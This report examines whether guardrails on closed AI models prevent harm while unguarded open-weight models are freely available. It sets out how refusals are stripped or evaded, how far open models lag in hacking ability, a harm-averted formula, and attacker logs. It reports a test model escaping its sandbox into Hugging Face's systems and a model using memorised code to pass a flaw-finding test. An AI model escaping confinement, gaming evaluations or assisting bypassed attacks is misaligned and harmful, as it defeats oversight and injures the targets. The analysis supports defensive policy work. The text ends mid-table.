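# Whether AI guardrails protect anyone when unguarded models are available

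## The argument that guardrails are wasted, and what would make it true

AI guardrails, also called safeguards, are the measures developers use to stop an AI model from helping someone do harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, devote money, computing power and staff time to keeping their models from assisting with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish capable models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. Some engineers, officials and researchers conclude that the guardrails on Claude or ChatGPT protect nobody, because a person with bad intentions will use something else. Others think guardrails still stop a good many people, expose some of the rest and give defenders more time.

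### What a guardrail consists of

A language model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model on text, and they can leave dangerous material out of that text as a first guardrail, so that the model never learns it. Most developers then train the model again on examples of requests it should refuse, which stores the refusal behavior in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

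The remaining layers sit outside the model. Filters, often smaller AI models, check each request and each answer. Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across each account's activity and ban accounts that seem malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and fraud. The company shared intelligence with authorities where it thought that appropriate. Some developers also check identities and limit sensitive functions to approved customers. Developers combine these layers because none is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, found that developers had made progress in combining them but that attackers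 still get through at a high rate.

How many of the layers stay in place depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or another host. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers cannot take back weights they have published and, by default, do not see what people do with them.

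| Layer | What becomes of it once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Stays, though a user can try to train it back in |
| Trained refusals | Stay in the file until a user removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work only if whoever runs the model chooses to run them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Vanish on private hardware, where there is no account |
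| Identity checks | Vanish, since anyone can pass on a copy |
| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible for copies people already have |

A developer that offers its open-weight model as a service can add protections to that service. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, can guard its own website, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that those protections disappear as soon as someone runs the weights elsewhere. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had few protections to lose. When SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, the model refused none of them.

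A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but they are cheap to remove. One method is to train the model a little more on examples of compliance. *Guardrails Under Test*, a counter-terrorism study, cites a case in which less than $200 of such training on a single graphics card cut a mid-sized open model's refusal rate to about 1%. Another method, called abliteration, needs no training. The user finds the small part of the model that governs refusal and disables it. When the study tested models on requests for help with terrorism, two whose guardrails had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Most people don't need to remove guardrails themselves, because others have already shared models without them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had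 more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their guardrails.

According to Bengio and colleagues, leaving material out of training can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as adding defences later, though it may also leave the model without some useful knowledge. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that no current method gives reliable assurance for a model whose weights are public.

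### The argument, premise by premise

Herman Õunapuu, a software engineer, put the case for waste bluntly in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post he wrote after Claude's guardrails stopped him working on a security flaw in his own product: "Bad actors reach their goals with or without your 'safe' models." David Sacks, an investor and White House technology adviser, has drawn a policy from a similar thought. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on several tests, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported. Sacks saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Laid out in full, the argument runs:

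1. Anyone who wants to do harm with AI can get an unguarded model.
2. That model is good enough for what they want to do.
3. Stopping such people is the only benefit guardrails have.
4. So the money spent on guardrails protects no one.

If the three premises are true the conclusion follows, so the dispute is about the premises.

The claim that anyone can get an unguarded model is well supported. Thousands are available ready-made. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI also tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that all of them could be tampered with, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that people *will* get one. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and they describe even removing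 a model from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Some models are also far too large to run on a home computer, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Guardrails Under Test* treats size as a logistical problem that lasts only until somebody offers a version without safeguards as an online service, which seems right.

Whether the unguarded model is good enough depends on the task and the date. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. That gap hardly matters for writing a fraudulent email, but it might matter a lot for finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software.

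The premise that guardrails have no other benefit looks the weakest of the three. An attacker who tries a closed model first and fails still leaves an account and a record of his requests, which investigators can use whether or not he later succeeds with another tool.

Few people who complain about guardrails accept the whole argument. Andrew Ng, an AI educator and defender of open models, quoted Sacks with approval in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. But in the same letter he wrote that "Guardrails on LLMs do have a place", for instance to block detailed directions for hurting people. Sacks's own remark covers only tasks that an unguarded model already does well, and leaves open what to do about tasks it can't do well.

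In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects even the narrow version, caricaturing the reasoning as "genie is out of the bottle, so release the bigger genie". He agrees that the ideal guardrail would refuse only requests that are plausibly harmful and that no other tool could fulfil. But he objects that nobody knows how to build one that precise, and that a system that must not let a dangerous request through will refuse some innocent ones. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that thousands of models stripped of their guardrails are in circulation. They want more investment in safeguards for open-weight models themselves, in effect hoping to make the first premise less true, and they want wider society to prepare for the misuse that gets through.

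### Marginal risk, turned round

Both camps are comparing what happens with a given safeguard or model to what happens without it. Kapoor and colleagues supplied the standard method for such comparisons. It assesses the *marginal risk* of open-weight models, which is the risk they add beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already pose. In six steps, the analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes how much of that harm already occurs, sets out the existing defences, presents evidence that open models add to the harm, estimates how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

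The results differ sharply between kinds of misuse. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the new ones as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the tuned model, and many such models would run on a phone. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

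Kapoor and colleagues ask what an open model adds to a world of closed models and search engines. The waste argument instead depends on how much harm a guardrail on one more model prevents in a world that already has unguarded models. In a safety policy clause quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI warns that a rival's release of a dangerous system without comparable protections could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

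Sceptics used to say that anything a chatbot could tell a terrorist was already on the internet. *Guardrails Under Test* tested this by having software run the equivalent web searches and grading the difference between the results and the models' answers. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. This is good evidence against the sceptics' claim, but it doesn't show that a person refused by a closed model would have no other source of help. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so at least 11 of the 15 were open-weight, which if anything suggests that open-weight models are a useful alternative for that person.

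A simple formula separates the quantities in dispute:

**harm averted = N × h × b × (1 − s × r)**

*N* is the number of people who would misuse the model if it had no guardrails, and *h* is the harm each would do. The guardrails block a share *b* of them. Of those blocked, a share *s* switch to another tool, and *r* is how useful that tool is to them compared with this model, from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good). *N* excludes people who would have chosen the other tool anyway, because this model's guardrails don't affect them.

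In an invented example, a thousand people would each do one unit of harm, and guardrails block 800 of them. If 30% of those blocked switch to a tool that is 70% as useful, those 240 people do 0.7 units each, or 168 in total, and the other 560 give up. The guardrails therefore avert 800 − 168 = 632 of the original 1,000 units. If instead 90% switch and their new tool is 90% as useful, the guardrails still avert 152 units. As long as guardrails block anyone, they avert no harm only if everyone they block switches to a tool that is just as good, meaning *s* and *r* both equal 1. These two conditions are the argument's first two premises.

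A single average can mislead, however, when a few people account for much of the harm. Suppose that ten determined attackers join the thousand people in the first example, and each can do 100 units of harm. The guardrails block half of the ten, and all of those blocked move to a tool that is 90% as useful. The guardrails then avert 10 × 100 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9), or 50, of this group's 1,000 units of harm. Across both groups they avert 682 of 2,000 units, or about a third, compared with nearly two thirds for the thousand alone. The argument that guardrails are wasted is badly wrong about the thousand but close to true of the ten, so how well it holds overall depends heavily on which group does most of the harm. That may well differ between fraud and biological weapons.

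The share who switch is also the hardest of these numbers to observe, because people who give up leave little trace, and those who move to a model on their own computer leave no record with any provider. The formula also omits what investigators learn from failed attempts, which counts in favor of guardrails. It omits two things that count against them: the harm that follows when they turn away people defending their own systems, and the money they cost. Someone could accept that guardrails prevent a fair amount of harm and still think the money would do more good elsewhere, which is a weaker claim than that guardrails protect no one.

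### Misuse guardrails and research on how models behave

"AI safety" spending also covers work to prevent harm that a model does without anyone asking for it, and the waste argument does not apply to that work. Bengio and colleagues call such cases malfunctions and distinguish them from malicious use, where a person sets out to do harm with a model. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework similarly lists safeguards against misuse separately from safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its makers did not intend.

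*The safety penalty*, from Cisco Talos, recounts an accident in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model, running in a test with its guardrails deliberately off, escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The people running the test had no wish to attack Hugging Face, so there was no misuser who could have taken a refused request to another model. Research that makes a model stay where its operators put it protects people from that model, however many unguarded ones are available for download. Badly behaved models from other developers remain dangerous, but their harm adds to that model's harm rather than replacing it.

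The two kinds of work share tools. Software that monitors a model's output may catch a criminal's request or the model's own error, and training can shape both what a model refuses and how it acts when left alone. A company may therefore not be able to cleanly separate its spending on the two, but the argument that guardrails are wasted applies only to the money spent on stopping people who could use an unguarded model instead.

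## What unguarded models can do and how far they trail

If a closed model refuses a request, the user loses little by switching to an open-weight model that can do the same job. Researchers have measured the gap between closed and open-weight models mainly in hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. They usually express it as a capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

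### The lag in hacking

The fullest public account of the lag is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a code. Someone technical with little knowledge of security could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten years, and the last eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older,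 overall and at each of the four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to do so. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

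AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had suggested a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. The difference matters because a human attacker could put a model that has lost track back on course.

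At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra computing can also make up for some lack of ability. In tests by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it was allowed two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million.

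AISI's networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones in some respects: nobody was monitoring them, they had no defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Guardrails hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI just asked again.

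AISI also warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict when open-weight models would match the unusually large jump made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI reported such a match in December, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and neither got through the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking,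 UK tests find* (2026) reported that Kimi refused no requests and that each successful attack cost about $42. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same since July, while the models available for download had become better at hacking.

### Why the estimates differ

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's range.

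The two organizations tested different models, but their choice of tests probably explains more of the difference. Epoch's index pools about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill, about seven months ahead of the trend. After such a jump, Epoch's index will tend to show open-weight models further behind than AISI's short tasks do, because those tasks also cover areas such as cryptography.

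The estimated lag of open-weight models was four months in July and six or seven in October, but the difference doesn't show that they are falling back. The estimates use different measures, and either could easily be off by two or three months. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 was already level with the closed models of February 2026, while Epoch puts GLM-5.3 level with those of roughly January or February. If both were exact, Z.ai would have made no progress between the two models. Yet Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

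| Who measured | What they tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 291 hacking tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Barry | About 15 hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
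| AISI | Three better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, not only hacking | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Closed models have been improving so fast that even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test of hacking ability in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The usefulness of the substitute, *r* in the formula for harm averted, was well below 1 for hard hacking tasks at the time, but it rose a great deal once Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

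These comparisons also apply only when the closed model answers the request. If it refuses, a model that is six months behind but does answer is more useful to the person asking.

### GLM-5.3 and its guardrails

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 than with its predecessor. Before publishing the weights, it held them back for about two weeks to complete security checks and strengthen its safeguards, and it said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported.

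The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested GLM-5.2 and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same match on its short tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

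Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on earlier ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model refused none of the attacks but completed only three, each at least once. Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model.

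In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used its memory of the original code from training, which can reveal the planted flaw. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well a model would do with unfamiliar software. Irregular saw the same behavior in closed models, so the absolute scores are more doubtful than the estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

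Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They also found that simple techniques for getting past its guardrails worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in both findings. It competes with Z.ai for customers, and it restricts access to its own strongest hacking models, a policy that is easier to justify if a freely available rival is dangerous. It also chose the attacks and built one of the two systems it compared. The finding about GLM-5.3 has outside support, since Irregular met no refusals either. Anthropic's finding that Claude resisted a set of simple techniques doesn't show that it would resist a skilled attacker.

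People who run the model privately can remove its guardrails, so the bypass rate hardly matters to them. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, made the same point about GLM-5.2, although it thought GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

### Firefox and Chrome

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches those users. The researchers, from Epoch, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn published fixes into an attack on the version still in use. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, and the computing cost about $1,000 for each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening the attacker's web page would have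 been enough to expose files on a person's computer, and possibly saved passwords. No company hosting the model refused the work or cut it off, although the researchers described it as a security exercise.

Such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the leading closed models. The $1,000 price understates the effort involved, because Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in all, including preliminary tests and building a realistic copy of the browser's environment to practice on. A real attacker might not need all of that, and anyone who got hold of a finished setup would need very little of it. Ament and colleagues designed the exercise to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but the first person to carry out such an attack would still need money and patience.

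Epoch spent about another $100,000 trying to get GLM-5.3 to break into Google's Chrome browser, but the model failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attempt might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then a few days from release.

The unguarded model was good enough against Firefox that a refusal by Claude would not have protected the browser's users from an attacker who was willing to switch models and could afford to. It is harder to draw a conclusion from the Chrome result, because Epoch did not report what a leading closed model would have done with the same budget. Guardrails on closed models may still protect Windows users, because Microsoft does not publish the code of its fixes. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work from the finished program instead.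 Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do this, though it expects the threat to grow.

Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions relied on. Both browsers now get weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow.

### Biology

Much less is known about how far open-weight models trail in biology. AISI says its hacking results cannot be used to draw conclusions about other abilities. The average lag of four months in general ability gives some reason to think open-weight models' textbook knowledge of biology is not far behind. But a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training material, which would make the model weaker on that subject than its general score suggests.

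The direct evidence is more about which questions models will answer than what a person could do with the answers. Neither SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 nor the comparison with web searches in *Guardrails Under Test* shows that a person could have made anything with the answers. The comparison also does not separate biological weapons from chemical, nuclear and explosive ones.

Testing how much a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen is far harder than testing whether it can attack a browser. Researchers can let a model loose on a copy of a company's network, where the worst outcome is a broken copy. They cannot have volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so they rely on written questions or harmless laboratory work that resembles the real thing. A person who gets good written advice still has to obtain materials and carry out delicate steps by hand. A gap of months between two models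 on a written test could therefore make no difference to what an untrained person achieves, while a small difference in troubleshooting advice could matter a great deal to someone who already has some training.

### What it takes to run one

GLM-5.3 is free to download, but running it takes costly hardware. Reports of its size differ. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a base model of 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. At one byte per parameter, the larger model would need 700 gigabytes of memory just to load. A top graphics card for a home computer holds about 32 gigabytes, so a user would need more than 20 of them, or ten for the smaller model. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each halves these numbers, usually with some loss of quality.

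Models small enough to run on one good graphics card trail further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models matched the leading models of up to a year earlier, a result listed in its *Open-weight models*. If that still holds, someone who runs models only at home is up to a year behind, rather than four to seven months.

Most people who want the full model will find it easier to rent. They can rent a server and install a copy, which costs more and takes some technical knowledge but keeps their requests away from any AI company, or they can pay a host that already runs the model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists a price of $1.40 per million tokens sent to the model and $4.40 per million received. Using a host takes almost no skill, but it gives up the privacy that makes an open-weight model attractive to a criminal, because the host has the user's account and payment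 details and can see every request. A host can filter requests and ban users just as Anthropic can, though Epoch's experience with Firefox suggests that hosts don't always do so.

Skill limits what people can do with the model once it is running. A beginner may not know what task to give it or may not recognize a wrong answer. Models that carry out long tasks by themselves reduce the skill needed, but even Kimi K3.1 Pro failed more often than it succeeded on AISI's better-defended networks, and someone has to notice such failures and decide what to try next. Determined attackers already have that skill or can hire someone who does. Hardware and skill therefore mostly limit casual misusers.

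### When a few months matter

For some kinds of harm, unguarded models have long been good enough. A fraudster who wants a convincing email gains almost nothing from a model that is better at mathematics or at attacking networks. In such cases *r* is close to 1 whatever the lag, and a guardrail prevents harm only if the person it refuses gives up. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe extends this point to much of organized cybercrime. He argues that no single difficult task holds most criminals back, and that a privately run model could speed up many ordinary tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. If he is right, finding the rarest flaws matters less than it seems, and GLM-5.2 was already good enough for a large share of this crime.

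Attacks that rely on unknown software flaws are different because attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws. Suppose a closed model can find a flaw in January and an open-weight model can find it in July. If the software's makers use the closed model to find the flaw and fix it by May, and users install the fix by June, attackers using the open-weight model are too late to exploit it. If the fix takes until September, they have two months. A six-month lag can therefore prevent a widespread attack, but only if defenders move fast enough. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, doubts that many can, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew does.

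Nothing like a software update can remove the danger of biological weapons. If unguarded models lag behind guarded ones, the lag would delay the arrival of an unguarded model that could help make such a weapon. Suppose, as an invented figure, that this model added a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. A six-month delay would then give a one-time reduction in risk of about half a percentage point, which could matter a great deal if millions of people might die. But after the delay, the full yearly risk would remain for as long as copies of the model existed, unless people had used the six months to improve detection or treatments.

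## Which tools known attackers use

Attackers don't all use unguarded models, and the companies that run closed ones still find serious misuse of them. In 2026, spies, extortionists and weapons engineers all used Claude, and many went to some trouble to get it, although capable open-weight models were free to download. Other attackers switched to a model that complied when one refused them.

### Who misused Claude

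Anthropic's September 2026 report attributes the misuse it describes to suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and political activists. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

Some of these attackers were well resourced. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic connects to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it. Other attackers were small. A group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organizations and used Claude to search network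 equipment for unknown flaws, finding more than a dozen possible ones in a month. One French-speaking activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 European political organizations, media outlets and suppliers. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the engineers asked Claude what had gone wrong.

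Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so attackers there hid their location, invented identities or bought access from unauthorized resellers, even though they could have downloaded another model without doing any of this.

The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models apart from one attempt by a rival company to copy Fable's abilities. It says safeguards greatly reduce what those models will do for an attacker. That may be right, but there could also be other reasons it found so little misuse. The general public can't use Mythos, Fable came out partway through the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

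Attackers may have stayed with Claude because it was better than the alternatives or because its guardrails seldom blocked them, and there is evidence for both. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building tools to spy on people in Iran, but it was less consistent when the attacker broke the work into smaller pieces. In a Chinese surveillance case, it refused at first but complied when the request was reworded, and in a related case it complied over many sessions. In the formula for harm averted, attackers who prefer closed models make *N* large, but if guardrails block only a few of them, *b* is small and the guardrails avert little harm. Serious attackers' use of Claude is therefore evidence against the claim that they always use other models, but it is not evidence that the guardrails were stopping them.

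### Logs from attackers' own machines

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, collected logs that some attackers had left exposed on the internet by mistake. The logs came from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, AI coding tools that record what the user types. The models involved were mostly closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

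Cisco Talos concluded that guardrails gave little protection, because most attackers could get the models to comply. The attackers used no sophisticated tricks, and often just claimed, falsely or without proof, that they owned the system or had permission to attack it. The conclusion is a judgement based on cases rather than a measurement, because the analysis describes about ten operations at length but gives neither the number of logs nor the share of requests that the models refused.

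In one operation, a French-speaking attacker with moderate skills used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into an automated tool for stealing passwords and source code. The target list had 9,180 entries, and the files the attacker collected appear to come from 54 of them. In another, a Chinese-speaking operator let an AI assistant carry out more than 4,200 actions over two very long sessions. The assistant found a way to watch recordings from other people's surveillance cameras without an account, but failed when told to take over a server.

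When models did refuse, they often refused late. One person with little programming knowledge, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted a tool for using them to flood targets with traffic. The model built the basic tool, then began treating the requests as suspicious and repeatedly declined to improve it. The model should never have built the tool, but its later refusals left the attacker with software they did not understand and struggled to repair, so Cisco Talos seems a little harsh in treating this as a failure of the guardrail.

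The same user could also get very different responses in different conversations. A Portuguese-speaking operator, whose 64 sessions included some work that may have been legitimate, asked a model to run a damaging attack on a live website. The model refused to do so without written authorization. In other conversations, the model accepted a short claim to own the site and helped try around 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

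Only one of the operations clearly fits the waste argument. A Spanish-speaking operator was looking for weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The operator spent a long time arguing with a model that resisted the requests, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's AI agent then copied an application's database, with details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. The first model's guardrail delayed the operator but did not protect any of those users.

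Cisco Talos warns in *The story behind the intelligence* that adversaries are "freely leveraging unconstrained models". Its own logs only modestly support that claim, since most of the attackers in them were persuading guarded models to help. But the logs come largely from programs tied to closed services, and an attacker who works entirely on a private model would be much less likely to leave such a log.

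### The trade in stolen access

Google's Threat Intelligence Group combines evidence from break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit, its own tracking of hacking groups, and misuse detected on Google's services, according to CyberInsider. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported that by September 2026 the Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that every hacking group used AI in some way. One criminal had used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers increasingly moving beyond basic prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

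These findings mostly concern what attackers do with AI, but Google's work on stolen accounts bears more on which AI they want. Underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) uses "LLMjacking" to mean the theft of AI services, which has left victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hultquist told the Financial Times that sellers offered access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, as 龙 reported in *黑客盯上AI“金矿*. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the developer banned the account.

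Criminals pay for stolen access to guarded models, which suggests that free unguarded ones don't serve them as well, though price may explain part of the demand. At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6, far less than renting a server that can run GLM-5.3. According to 龙, some criminals and state-backed groups also avoid renting servers by installing their own models on ones hijacked from companies.

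Stolen access also hides the attacker. Anthropic found that criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took API keys from the companies they broke into. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid service, so the thieves' activity appeared under the victim's name. They used one stolen key to run further attacks for about three weeks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

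A Russian-speaking criminal tried to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, including attacks on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, and Anthropic says they all failed. The desire for cheap computing can't explain that effort, so the attacker evidently thought the newest closed model was worth much more than anything available for download.

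### Attackers who move on

The broadest evidence of switching comes from the third annual report on AI in cyberattacks by ReliaQuest, a security company. According to Antipov (2026) in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, ReliaQuest found that the guardrails on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok interrupted attacks partway through, and that criminals had no dependable way round them. Attackers were therefore moving to uncensored versions of open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which they ran on their own machines. These models gave worse results but behaved more predictably, and no company could end the session.

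Antipov's headline describes a mass boycott of the big services by hackers, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic, Google and Talos found. He gives no figure for how many criminals have moved. He also reports ReliaQuest's conclusion that guardrails hinder attackers and that defenders still have the advantage, which gives guardrails more effect than the waste argument allows. If criminals accept a weaker tool because of guardrails, then *s* is high but *r* is below 1, and the guardrails prevent some harm even though the criminals carry on.

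ReliaQuest and Talos disagree about how easily attackers get past guardrails, perhaps because they observed attackers working in different ways. A person at a keyboard can argue with a model after a refusal, but an unattended attack may stop. Unattended attacks could therefore benefit more from a predictable model than a clever one. If Google is right that attackers are automating more of their work, this would push more of them towards unguarded models.

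Several of Anthropic's cases, and one of Talos's, show what particular people did after a guardrail or ban stopped them.

| Who | What stopped them | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an AI platform for virologists | Refusals, then a ban | Returned within days and sent refused requests to more permissive models |
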